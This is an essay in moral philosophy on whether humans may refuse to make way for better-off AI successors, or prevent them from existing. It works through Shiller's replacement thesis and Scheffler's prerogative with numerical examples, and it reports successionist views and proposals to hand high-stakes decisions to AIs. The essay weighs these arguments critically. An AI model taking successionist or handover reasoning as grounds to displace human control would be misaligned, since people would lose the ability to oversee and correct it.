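# Refusing to Make Way for Better AI Successors and Preventing Them from Existing

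## The question and the terms it is asked in

The Artificial Replacement Thesis is the claim in moral philosophy that once people can design artificial beings who live much better lives than humans do and make better use of resources, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the resources to them. The philosopher Derek Shiller named the thesis in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller uses "humanity" to mean the biological species. Some writers also use the word to include AI descendants, and by their definition replacement would not count as extinction.

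A *successor civilization* is a future society of AI beings whose lives are much better than human lives. *Refusal* is declining to give up one's own life, resources or place so that successors can exist or flourish. *Prevention* is acting so that successors whom others would have created never come to exist. Most people would want to refuse. One natural ground for refusing is that morality leaves each person some room to look after themselves, so nobody has to give up a home, let alone a life, whenever somebody else would get more out of it. Even if that is right, it is much less clear that the same permission covers prevention. Whether successors really would be conscious and better off is a separate and difficult factual question, but the moral puzzle arises only if they would be, so we will assume that they would.

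### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every respect that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion, friendship and creativity. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to build them without human failings, by which he means ageing, disease, cruelty, arbitrary bias and desires that nothing could satisfy. He points out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone's life go well. He admits that he cannot properly defend the possibility of artificial consciousness in a short paper.

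His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He argues for it from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which fewer people would dispute. Under that principle, people should not improve their own lives when doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits themselves, even if the choice changes who comes to exist. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffer for it would never have existed without the pollution.

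Shiller then argues that there is no good place to draw a line between the two principles. The obvious candidate is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which he considers highly suspect. He also argues that good effects must carry some weight, because any large policy decision has both good and bad effects in the far future, and someone who counted only the bad ones could hardly approve of anything. This argument is weaker than it looks, since benefits could offset harms within a policy without giving anyone a reason to produce benefits for their own sake.

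Shiller argues that human lives fall well below the best that a life could be, and that artificial lives could come much closer. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are finite and would go further if people used them for artificial beings. Once people can create such beings, the beneficent choice is to make the next generation artificial. Shiller likens this to procreative beneficence, Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, among the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. In Shiller's view, it makes no moral difference that the child is made of silicon.

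He answers three objections, all of them about whether anything valuable would go missing. Perhaps imperfection gives human life its depth. Then designers can build in the most beneficial amount of it, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right share of misery. Perhaps medicine could perfect humans instead. Shiller expects that to be harder than starting from scratch, and even perfected humans would need food and space. Perhaps humans add to the diversity of the world. Artificial beings could be more varied still, he replies, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities. (In a footnote he calls a stronger thesis about equally plausible, namely that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose.)

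Shiller does not defend forcing replacement on living people, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. Extinction could come about by generational replacement, or by a gradual decline in which each generation is much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have the company of their artificial progeny. He would not bar anyone from having natural children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty. He allows that humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on as before, and concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

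These disclaimers narrow the dispute. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only where the cost to present people is comparatively low, so a person can refuse to be killed for the sake of successors without disagreeing with Shiller. The dispute is over resources and what to build. Shiller does not discuss whether anyone may stop *other* people from building successors. If anything, his remarks about reproductive autonomy favour leaving them alone, because if people may choose what kind of children to have, someone who wants artificial children can claim the same freedom.

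Shiller closes with three replies open to the sceptic, who can deny that artificial minds are possible or knowable, hold that human value is irreplaceable, or maintain that people owe little to future generations. His caution about duty leaves room for a fourth, which he does not list. Someone could accept that successors would make the world better and still say, "I am permitted not to make way for them." The question is then how far that permission extends.

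### Who wants replacement

By 2026 the idea had a following outside philosophy journals. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor". The organiser was Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, and the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Not everyone there held this view. Some were transhumanists, who would rather upgrade humans than replace them, and Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the room that AI should remain a tool. But a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that he could accept humans not surviving at all, because AIs had learned from human text and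 so the human spirit would live on in some sense. Samuel calls the movement highly influential. Her evidence is the symposium and a list of prominent sympathisers, which shows that the view has real adherents but not how many.

The adherents give different reasons for their view. Shiller argues from how good the successors' lives would be. Richard Sutton, a well-known researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and reward), has called succession inevitable and added that "we should not resist" it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. If succession is inevitable, trying to prevent it is futile, but that doesn't show that succession is good or that trying to prevent it is wrong.

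Among the opponents, Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, calls these ideologies "both false and dangerous". Most of his essay is about why they spread. He argues that people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster but want to be the heroes of their own story, and that a doctrine that treats the disaster as good news relieves the tension. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. The objection is fair as a point about truth, but Kulveit says openly that he is not examining truth there. In an appendix, he argues directly against succession. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he says, so the main ways to bring succession about involve force or trickery, and people alive today have no right to decide on extinction for everyone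 who might come after them. He leaves open that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. He and Shiller both reject force, but they disagree about whether a slow and voluntary replacement would be a good thing for people to choose now.

Samuel's own objection is instead that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This gives people a reason to refuse to make way for AI successors, but no obvious reason to prevent those successors from existing, since they would presumably be valuable to themselves too.

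Company leaders tend to distance themselves from all this. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) opens with a May 2026 post in which Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a public dispute that November over a narrower question, whether people should step aside and let AI decide. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it is "absurd" to suggest he wants humans to surrender their free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The questions of handing over decisions and of being replaced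 overlap more in who argues about them than in content, because people could hand over decisions without losing their lives or their place in the world, and they could also keep every decision and choose to die out.

### Six ways of saying no

"Saying no to AI successors" covers very different kinds of conduct. Here are six, roughly in order of how much each affects others.

1. Refusing to die for successors. A person, or a whole generation, goes on living although their deaths would free resources for better lives.
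2. Refusing to hand over resources. Landowners keep their land and countries keep their electricity, although successors would get more good out of both.
3. Declining to build them. An engineer turns down the job, or a company never starts the project.
4. Stopping one's own project. A laboratory gets halfway to building successors and cancels the work.
5. Stopping other people's projects. A government bans the work, a group of states withholds the chips, or a saboteur wrecks the data centre.
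6. Destroying AI beings that already exist. Somebody deletes successors who are already conscious and living well.

Refusing to die, keeping one's resources and declining to build successors all count as refusal, while stopping other people's projects counts as prevention. A laboratory that cancels its own work falls between the two, because it acts to end something already under way but leaves everyone else free to continue. Destroying existing successors falls outside both categories, and is killing if the beings are what the argument assumes they are.

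Real cases do not always fit neatly into the list. Suppose a power company declines to supply a successor project. On its face this is act 2, a refusal to hand over resources. But if no other company can supply the power, the refusal ends the project as surely as a ban would. And if the successors are already running and need the electricity to keep existing, withholding it looks close to act 6. So a label from the list never settles a case by itself, and one also has to ask who already exists and what would have happened otherwise.

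### Permissions, prohibitions and harms

On the simplest moral theory, the right act is always the one with the best results, counting everyone equally. A *prerogative* (in full, an agent-centred prerogative) is a permission to do less good than this theory requires by giving extra weight to one's own interests. For example, most people think a nurse who has saved for a two-week seaside holiday may take it, even though the money would do far more good as a donation for malaria nets.

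A *constraint* is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would have the best results. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls it an agent-centred restriction. The nurse may not steal as much money as her holiday costs from a colleague's handbag, even if she means to spend all of it on malaria nets. Her prerogative lets her do less good than she could, while the constraint forbids one way of doing more.

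The *doing/allowing distinction* is the view that causing harm is harder to justify than letting the same harm happen. For example, someone who walks past a neighbour's wilting tomatoes in a dry week allows them to die, while someone who pours weedkiller on them kills them. The neighbour loses the tomatoes either way, but will feel very differently about the two people.

To *harm* someone, in the usual sense, is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been (philosophers call this comparative harm), and to *benefit* them is to make them better off. Both depend on the *baseline*, the course of events used for comparison. Suppose a woman drives a colleague to work every morning for a year and then stops. He is worse off than he was the week before, but no worse off than if she had never offered. For a cancelled successor project, the baseline could be the world in which the builders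 finished their work or the world in which nobody ever tried, and whether anything was lost depends on which baseline is used.

On a *person-affecting view*, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If a couple who could have had a happy third child stop at two, then, leaving aside the feelings of the parents and siblings, the outcome is no worse on this view, because there is no child who missed out. Someone who still thinks the outcome is slightly worse is appealing to an *impersonal reason*, a reason to bring about the better outcome even if no particular individual is better off for it.

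Person-affecting views face the *non-identity problem*. A choice can leave future people badly off and also be the reason those particular people exist. If their lives are worth living, the choice has not made them worse off than they would have been without it. The problem is to explain what, if anything, is wrong with such a choice.

Shiller's polluters are a case of this kind, which explains why both of his principles apply "even if" the choice changes who comes to exist. This is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent successors, because the polluters could offer a defence similar to "They would never have existed, so nobody was harmed", which makes that defence less convincing.

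### One life against a thousand units

Some invented numbers make the cases easier to compare. One human life that successors would displace counts as 1 unit of well-being. The land, energy and materials that sustain that life would support ten successors, each with a life worth 100 units, for a total of 1,000. Nobody knows how to measure lives on such a scale. The gap is deliberately large so that disputes over the exact figures don't remove the problem.

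Acts 1, 5 and 6 each leave the world with 1 unit where there could have been 1,000, a shortfall of 999. In act 1, a person refuses to die. In act 5, a person stops a neighbour from building the ten successors, and so keeps the resources for one human life. In act 6, a person deletes the ten just after their lives have begun and takes the resources back. Hardly anybody regards the three acts as morally equal, although anyone who judged acts by totals alone would have to. Because the totals are the same, they cannot explain why people judge the acts differently.

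It also matters whether the displaced human is already alive. On the slow route that Shiller favours, the displaced human would otherwise have been born decades from now, so the choice is between two sets of people who don't yet exist. The sum is the same if the displaced human is already alive, but a living person has a life to lose and can object to losing it. A permission to favour *oneself* fits that person far more easily than it fits a merely possible human.

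The answer depends on three questions. The first is whether the permission protects only what a person already has, or also allows her to act against others to keep it. Most people would let the nurse spend her savings on a trip to the sea, but not steal from a colleague to pay for it. The second is whether prevention is something people do to others or a way of not helping them. A regulator who closes a laboratory plainly does something to the engineers, but it is less clear that he does anything to the successors. The third is whether there are any successors for him to affect if the closure means that they never exist.

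## How a permission not to sacrifice oneself works

### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, objects to theories that always demand the best outcome. People care about their work, their friends and their children without first checking how much these matter from an impartial point of view, but such theories let them spend time and money on these things only in proportion to their impartial importance. Scheffler's remedy is the prerogative, which lets people give extra weight to their own concerns, up to a limit.

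This differs from Mill and Sidgwick's older argument that people usually do the most good by looking after themselves because they know their own needs best. That argument would be a weak justification for refusing to make way for AI successors. If people may keep their resources only because they use them efficiently, they lose that permission once a successor could use them more efficiently.

Scheffler restated his rule in a 1992 essay, "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", which the revised edition of the book reprints. Call the act a person would prefer P. She may do P unless she has some alternative, A, that meets both of these conditions:

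- A produces a better outcome overall than P, counting everyone equally.
- The total net loss to others from her doing P rather than A is more than M times the net loss to her from doing A rather than P.

An agent may count her own interests up to M times as heavily as anyone else's. Let L be the net loss to others if she refuses the better alternative, and C her own net loss if she accepts it. She is required to accept it only if L is greater than M × C. For example, if a mother could give up her life to save strangers, L would be the strangers' gain minus her children's loss.

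The comparison covers every better alternative, not just the best one. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, illustrates why this matters with the example of a woman who can give a charity all her money, most of it or none. The outcomes are worth 100, 99 and 50, and her costs are 10, 1 and 0. Suppose M is 6. If she compares giving nothing only with giving everything, giving nothing looks permissible, because she would do 50 more units of good at a cost of 10, a ratio of 5, which is below M. But giving most of her money would do 49 more units of good at a cost of 1, so she may not keep it all. She need not give the rest, because the last unit of good would cost her another 9.

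The rule leaves anyone free to choose the sacrifice. If a woman wants to give up her life, worth 1 unit, so that successors can have lives worth 1,000, her alternative, A, is to live on. That is not better overall, so it cannot count against her choice. Without the condition that A must be better overall, the rule could forbid her to volunteer. With M at 2,000, for example, her own life would count for 2,000 and the successors' gain for only 1,000. Scheffler leaves volunteers free because his complaint was about people having to abandon their own projects. That complaint doesn't apply to someone who abandons them willingly, or whose project is to make the world as good as possible.

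Scheffler finds constraints hard to justify, so he examines theories with the prerogative but no constraints. Under such a theory, anyone may always bring about the best outcome, so a builder may kill the woman to free her resources for ten successors. The prerogative frees her from any duty to sacrifice herself, but she also needs a constraint against killing to protect her from others.

### Giving up a life and giving up a place

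If a woman refuses to die for the ten successors from the running example, L is 1,000 and C is 1, so her refusal is permitted only if M is at least 1,000. (Scheffler's 1982 wording compares the sacrifice with the overall shortfall of 999 instead, which makes no practical difference here.) This calculation assumes that beings who never come to exist can be among the "others" who lose something, which many philosophers deny.

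Now suppose that the replacement is peaceful, as Shiller proposes. Nobody dies early. The woman lives out her life in comfort, but she has no descendants, and she knows that humanity is giving up its place in the world. If this makes her 0.1 units worse off and the successors still stand to gain 1,000, she now needs an M of 10,000.

| What making way would cost her | Smallest M that lets her refuse |
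|---|---|
| 1 unit (her life) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 units | 2,000 |
| 0.1 units (descendants and a place) | 10,000 |
| 0.01 units | 100,000 |
| nothing | no M is large enough |

These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. The gentler the replacement, the weaker this defence of refusing it. Likewise, a passer-by may refuse to run into a burning house to save a stranger, but he must still phone the fire brigade.

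This makes it hard to answer Shiller by appealing to the prerogative, because his argument depends on the sacrifice being small, and the permission fails when the sacrifice is that small.

The natural reply is that 0.1 is far too low. Scheffler warns against measuring losses in money alone, and he observes that people generally find it harder to give up something they have than to go without something they never had. A woman may have spent forty years teaching a dying language to children so that somebody will speak it after her. If no more children are born, her life's work loses most of its point. Perhaps she loses 0.5 units, in which case she needs an M of only 2,000. Somebody who would rather die than see humanity fade out may put the loss above 1.

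But the reply applies person by person. The language teacher's neighbour never wanted children and does not much mind who inherits the Earth, so his loss might be 0.01 or less. Scheffler's rule could permit the teacher but not her neighbour to refuse, although the successors would gain just as much in either case. That makes sense for a permission based on people's own projects, but the general claim that *humans* may refuse doesn't follow from it.

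### How large M could be

Scheffler never puts a number on M, and he calls the mathematical precision of his formula "wholly artificial", but ordinary opinions give a rough idea of M's size. If the nurse would lose a thousandth of a unit by giving up her seaside holiday, and the same money spent on malaria nets would save one life worth 1 unit, then anyone who thinks she may still take the holiday is using an M of at least 1,000. So the M that would permit someone to refuse to die for ten successors is less outlandish than it sounds.

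An M of 10,000 is much harder to accept. Suppose a man can save a hundred people by pulling a lever that will crush his little finger, which is worth 0.01 units to him. With M at 10,000, he may keep the finger and let them all die. Even with M at 1,000, he may let ten people die to keep it, which most people would find appalling. People's beliefs about the nurse and the man with the lever seem to require different values of M, perhaps because the nurse could face a similar demand every time she had any money, while the man faces his only once.

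Another option is that some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others would gain. Scheffler raises this possibility and leaves it open. If death is such a sacrifice, a person may refuse to die for ten successors or for ten billion. This seems to me the best defence of refusing to die. It doesn't help with peaceful replacement, though, where people keep their lives and lose only their descendants and their place. That would need a separate argument that morality can never require this loss, but plenty of people already go without children for much smaller reasons.

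### When the stakes grow

With a fixed M, how much a person has to give up depends heavily on how much good it would do. Mulgan objects with the case of an affluent donor who hears a rumour that Oxfam's efficiency has changed. Suppose she has to give a tenth of her income at normal efficiency. If Oxfam has become ten times as efficient, she has to keep giving until giving another dollar would hurt her ten times as much. Until she finds out whether the rumour is true, she has little idea how much she has to give. Mulgan thinks it unreasonable to make her so completely a "hostage to fortune".

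The problem is worse with successors, because nobody knows how many of them could live on one person's resources. If a hundred could, rather than ten, the M needed to permit someone to refuse to die rises from 1,000 to 10,000. A person could lose her permission to stay alive because an engineer improved a cooling system and more successors could then run on the same resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) takes seriously the prospect of digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", so the large numbers are not just contrived for the sake of argument.

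Mulgan's solution is to make the prerogative non-proportional, so that the sacrifice a person owes rises more slowly than the stakes. He considers two ways to do this.

One option is to let M rise with the cost. In his example, each of the first ten units of cost counts double, and each further unit counts five times. A woman can produce outcomes worth 50, 75 or 100, at costs to herself of 0, 10 and 17. She has to choose 75 over 50, because the gain of 25 exceeds her weighted cost of 20. She doesn't have to go on to 100, because the last seven units of cost count as 35, which exceeds the further gain of 25. If M were fixed at 2, she would have to produce the outcome worth 100. This version helps people who are refusing to die, but it does much less for people who would lose only their place, because small costs get little extra weight.

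The other way is to keep M fixed and let each further unit of good to others count for less. Suppose, for illustration, that the good counts by its square root. The successors' 1,000 units then count as about 32, and 10,000 units count as 100. When the number of successors goes up tenfold, the M needed to refuse to die rises from about 32 to 100, instead of from 1,000 to 10,000. Peaceful replacement still needs an M ten times as large as replacement by death.

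Mulgan developed the idea further in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997). His theory slows the growth of the demands without stopping it. He accepts that, in the version where M rises with the cost, rescuing enough people would outweigh any given cost. The same is true of the square-root formula. A formula that levelled off completely would prevent this, but then a million more wonderful lives could count for almost nothing.

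### Dividing the universe

Some writers would rather reduce the conflict by letting humans keep nearby resources. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that are well tested and willing to revise their moral views. As a compromise, humans could have the solar system and a large share of other resources, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach anyway.

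Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a similar division. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life on Earth, and turn everything else within reach into whatever has the most moral value. The universe has at least a hundred billion galaxies, so humans could keep the entire Milky Way, with its at least hundred billion stars, and still leave nearly everything to others. Humans would lose some future space missions and some astronomy, but they have launched only five interstellar probes so far.

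To see how Scheffler's rule applies, suppose one person would hardly miss her share of distant space, which would support successors' lives worth a million units.

| Option | Successors' gain | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 |
| Give up distant space only | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Give up distant space and her life | 1,001,000 | 1.001 |

When M is 1,000, she is not permitted to keep everything, because giving up distant space would do a billion times as much good as harm to her. But she may keep her life, since giving that up as well would add 1,000 units of good for a further loss to her of 1. Mulgan's donor likewise had to give most of her money but not all of it.

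The division does not make the rest of her refusal easier to defend. Baum and Owe stress that humans would keep only a tiny fraction of the cosmos, so the side favouring replacement would lose very little. That is a good reason for two sides to strike a bargain. Under Scheffler's rule, however, fractions are irrelevant, and the 1,000 units that successors could have had on Earth still count as 1,000. Similarly, a man who has given a million pounds to charity still may not let a child drown to keep his shoes dry. If the only thing left at stake on Earth is humanity's place, and losing it counts as a loss of 0.1, she still needs an M of 10,000 to keep it. Baum and Owe also admit that they cannot definitively refute someone who wants to optimise Earth too.

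Fractions do matter if each further unit of good counts for less than the one before. On the square-root formula, the first million units weigh 1,000, and the 1,000 units from Earth add only half a unit to that. She could then keep her place with an M of 5. Anyone who wants to defend both the division and humanity's keeping Earth therefore has a reason to prefer this version of the prerogative. The drawback is that the successors who could have lived on Earth count for very little, merely because so many others are doing well elsewhere.

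Humans might even be better off if they made way. According to a forum post, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a world in which digital minds vastly outnumbered humans would produce far more resources than a world without them. The digital minds could take nearly all of those resources and still leave a share that humans might accept. If that share made humans as well off as before, they would lose nothing materially by making way, and they could not justify refusing on material grounds, whatever the value of M.

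Humans would still lose control. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and that AIs in charge might benefit billions of digital beings for every human who lost a say. This may show that the handover would be better overall. A person who claims a prerogative can grant that and still say she doesn't have to go along with it, but she would need an enormous M, because her loss would be small and billions would benefit.

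A better worry is that the division might not last. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become so much more capable that humans are unlikely to keep making the important decisions in the long run, and humans might then lose control of the solar system too. Suppose that agreeing to the division carries a one in a hundred chance that the woman will eventually lose her life. That adds 0.01 units to her expected loss. She would still need an M of about 90 million to refuse, so on these figures the risk is far too small, compared with the gains, to restore her permission.

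### Who holds the permission

So far the person refusing has been an individual deciding about her own life and share of resources, but in practice governments and companies would make many of the decisions. Scheffler says in a footnote that he takes ordinary morality to give each individual a single general prerogative, and that groups have prerogatives, in the plural, only because each member has one. He was explaining his choice of words, not discussing governments. But his rationale also suggests that prerogatives belong to individuals, since it rests on the fact that each person has a life to lead and sees the world from inside it.

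The M needed to justify refusing depends greatly on whose lives may be given extra weight. Suppose a country has a million people, each using resources that could support ten successors. A minister has the deciding vote on whether the country should make way, and everyone, including her, will die if it does. The successors would gain a billion units. If she can give extra weight only to her own life, she needs an M of nearly a billion to vote no, because the other citizens' lives count only at their ordinary weight. If she can give extra weight to every citizen's life, an M of 1,000 is enough, just as it was for one person.

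A personal permission covers less of a decision the more that decision determines what happens to other people. This applies to the head of a laboratory who can cancel a project on which a billion successors depend. She may care a great deal about humanity, and her distress at its end is part of the harm to her, but it is still only one person's distress. Her permission to favour herself does not extend to saving everyone else, so she needs a separate justification for that.

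The strongest case for a collective permission starts from delegation. People often appoint others to use their permissions for them. A man who may refuse to sell his house, for example, may have a solicitor refuse on his behalf, even though she doesn't own it. If each of the million citizens may refuse to make way, it would be strange if they could do so individually but not through a government they had chosen. Besides, no one can preserve humanity's place alone. Languages and countries depend on many people, so a permission that people could exercise only separately would be of little use for protecting what they share.

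But a state has no life of its own to lead, so Scheffler's reason for the prerogative does not apply to it directly. It would also be dangerous to let groups count their own members a thousand times over. A rich country could use that permission to turn away refugees even if they would die as a result, or to ignore a famine that it could end for the price of a new motorway. Many people think that governments may favour their own citizens, but few would let them do so by a factor of a thousand. Officials also usually have a *duty* to look after the people they serve, which is different from a permission to favour oneself, and the limits of that duty need a separate argument.

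Delegation seems the better basis for a collective permission, because it doesn't require a group mind or a special value for nations. It also limits what the group may do. A government can refuse on behalf of citizens who would themselves refuse, and it can keep the land and power stations that they own together. But some citizens would gladly make way, and Scheffler's rule leaves them free to do so. They have not asked the government to refuse for them, so it cannot use *their* permissions to justify stopping them from giving their own resources to successors.

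## Why a permission to refuse may not be a permission to harm

### The uncle's money

Scheffler's rule compares what a person would lose with what everyone else would lose, but ignores how the others would come to lose it. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, a 1984 review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that the rule could therefore permit killing for money. Most people believe that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to let a man keep his $10,000, it is also large enough to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

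Suppose that $10,000 is worth 0.01 units to the man, and that the stranger's life and the uncle's life are worth 1 unit each. The rule lets him keep his money and let the stranger die only if M is at least 100. But an M of 100 also lets him kill his uncle for $10,000, because in both cases he ends up 0.01 units better off and someone else loses 1 unit. If M is only 50, he may not kill his uncle, but he must pay to save the stranger, so the rule either permits too much or demands too much.

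Scheffler calls the principle behind the example the *symmetry condition*. If a person may allow a harm of a certain size to avoid a certain loss, then, other things being equal, she may also inflict a harm of that size to avoid the same loss. He calls a prerogative that works this way a *pure-cost* prerogative, since it depends only on the size of the gains and losses.

In the running example, a woman needs an M of 1,000 to refuse to die for ten successors. Now suppose that her neighbour is about to build the ten, and that they will use up the resources that keep her alive unless she stops him. She stands to lose 1 unit and the successors 1,000, so an M of 1,000 also lets her stop him. Or suppose that the ten are already running on those resources, and she can get them back only by deleting the successors. An M of 1,000 permits that too. Refusal, prevention and killing get the same verdict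 whenever the sums match. (If beings who never exist can't lose anything, stopping the neighbour becomes easier to justify.)

Scheffler observes that some critics who agreed about the uncle took the example to show that a permission to favour oneself must come with a constraint against harming, while others took it as a reason to give up the permission. Kagan leans towards giving it up, and ends his review by suggesting that the common intuition that morality cannot demand so much may be mistaken. So the example could support either the view that people may refuse to make way for successors but not harm them, or the view that people have to make way.

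### When the sums differ

The symmetry condition permits less than it first appears to, because people usually give up very little by not harming others. Scheffler's example is a famine in a distant country. Saving people from starvation could take most of someone's income, whereas not sending them poisoned food requires no sacrifice. So a person who is permitted to keep their income is not thereby permitted to send the poisoned food.

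Prevention is often like the poisoned food in this respect. Suppose a company plans to build ten successors near another star, and a woman on Earth dislikes the idea but would lose only 0.001 units if it went ahead. She would need an M of a million to be permitted to sabotage the launch, so she could easily be permitted to stay alive without being permitted to sabotage it.

Sabotage can also have a larger effect than refusal, because a person who refuses can withhold only her own share of resources, while a saboteur can stop a project that many people's shares would have supported. Like the minister with the deciding vote, a saboteur acting for her own sake can give extra weight only to her own life, so the M she needs to justify sabotage grows with the size of the project.

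A pure-cost prerogative can therefore permit refusal and forbid prevention in many real cases, but only because the amounts at stake happen to differ. That difference disappears when the project is next door and will kill the woman.

### What murder costs the murderer

Scheffler also objects that Kagan counts only the money. A man who murders his uncle for $10,000 also suffers fear, shame and self-loathing, and he risks prison and the loss of everyone who loved him. If these make him 0.2 units worse off on average, and the money makes him only 0.01 units better off, the murder leaves him 0.19 units worse off overall. He loses nothing by sparing his uncle, so no M is large enough to permit the murder. Keeping money he already has brings him a few pangs of guilt at most, so the rule can still permit him to keep it.

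This reply does not apply well to successors. An official who signs an order closing a laboratory breaks no law, and she can do it with a clear conscience. A saboteur does risk prison, but the risk hardly matters if her life is at stake. The penalties for murder protected the uncle only because $10,000 was worth so little by comparison. Suppose the saboteur has a one in ten chance of a prison sentence that would be as bad for her as losing 0.3 units. Her expected net gain from the sabotage falls from 1 unit to 0.97, and the M she needs rises from 1,000 to about 1,031.

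A pure-cost prerogative gives even less protection to successors who already exist. If the law treats them as property and most people think of them as software, somebody could delete ten of them without feeling ashamed or fearing arrest. The prerogative therefore makes killing successors easier to justify in a society that cares less about them.

Scheffler considers a similar objection about psychopaths. A man without a conscience would feel little of the distress that murder causes decent people, so the rule seems to let him kill in cases where it forbids them to kill. And perhaps decent people feel horror at killing only because they grew up with a morality that treats killing as worse than letting die. If they came to believe Scheffler's theory, the horror might fade, and the theory would lose its grounds for forbidding them to kill.

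He answers that the horror may well be natural, and may explain the morality instead of resulting from it. He adds that not all the penalties are emotional, and that a man who murders without a qualm may still do great damage to his own life. This is believable about someone who kills his uncle, but much less so about someone who votes to cancel a computing project. Few people have a natural horror of cancelling one, and it is hard to see how the vote would ruin anyone's character.

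### If everybody did it

The uncle example also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If people routinely killed for profit, nobody would be safe. People already routinely keep most of their money while strangers die, and Scheffler calls the resulting world miserable but still much better than a war of all against all.

But no single murder has these effects, and the rule applies to each act separately. Scheffler suggests that we could judge general rules instead. The good done by a rule against harming people for gain might outweigh the burden on those who have to obey it, even when their own interests get extra weight. He finds this plausible but does not work out how to weigh a rule's benefits against its burdens, and he allows that the argument might support only a rule of thumb.

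The contrast between the two general practices mostly disappears in the case of successors. No successors exist if everybody refuses to build them or give them resources, or if some people try to build them and governments shut down every project. By assumption, the world misses out on the same enormous amount of good either way. A general practice of lawful prevention would frustrate the builders, but it would not be a war of all against all.

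The argument from general practice counts against private saboteurs much more than against legislators, because if people wrecked data centres whenever they disapproved of what was inside, everyone who relied on data centres would suffer. It also counts against deleting successors who already exist. A general practice of killing conscious beings for their electricity would be a catastrophe for the successors, and perhaps also for humans if the successors adopted it.

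### A prerogative that excludes harm

Scheffler describes a *no-harm* prerogative that rules out harming for gain in every case. A person may give her own interests extra weight, but she may not harm others in pursuit of an outcome worse than the best available. This was his original version, in his 1977 doctoral dissertation. He replaced it with the pure-cost version in the 1982 book and defended it again in the 1992 essay.

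The no-harm prerogative is weaker than a constraint, because it still lets a builder kill the woman to bring about the best outcome. She may refuse to cooperate or run away. But if she can save herself only by injuring him, she has to let him kill her, because her survival would leave the world 999 units short of the best outcome. Her permission to refuse to die therefore has little value, since she may not fight back.

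The no-harm prerogative also forbids some compromises. Scheffler describes an abstract case with three options, which can be applied to successors. An inventor can build none, build ten and let them have his land, or build ten and kill three to keep part of it. Suppose M is large enough to let him build none. Killing three would still leave seven excellent lives, which is far better than none, but the no-harm prerogative forbids it because he would be harming the three for the sake of an outcome that is not the best. He may therefore choose the worst option or the best one, but not the one in between. This is less odd than it sounds, since most people think that a couple may have no children or three children, but may not have three and then kill one.

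A critic can object that the no-harm prerogative is unstable. People are given a prerogative because they care especially about their own lives and projects, but they care in this way whether they are harming others or merely failing to help, so this concern cannot explain why the prerogative excludes harm. Any reason that could explain it would seem to show that harming is worse in general, and would then also count against harm that produces the best outcome. If the critic is right, Scheffler must either return to the pure-cost prerogative or accept full constraints, which he finds hard to justify. He once thought the objection decisive, so he changed his theory before the 1982 book.

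In the 1992 essay, Scheffler replies that a reason could support the limited ban without supporting the full one. One such reason might be the danger of a general practice of harming for gain, which is not an objection to harm that does the most good. Another might be that a ban on harming is easier to teach, absorb and obey than a duty to prevent harm. Such bans also fit the ordinary sense of what a person is responsible for. If people are morally allowed to fall short of the best in some ways but not others, the distinction between harming and failing to prevent harm could be a sensible place to draw the line. Scheffler claims only that reasons of this kind are possible. This answers a charge of inconsistency but does not show that the no-harm prerogative is correct.

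The point about teaching gives more support to protecting existing successors than possible ones. A child who can learn not to kill people can also learn not to delete conscious machines. She would have more trouble learning not to harm successors who will never exist, since philosophers disagree about whether such harm is possible.

The outcome of the dispute about stability makes little difference to prevention. By assumption, stopping a successor project leaves the world worse than it could have been. If the woman would also harm someone by stopping the builder's project, both the no-harm prerogative and a full constraint against harming forbid her to stop it. The two views differ about whether the builder may kill her.

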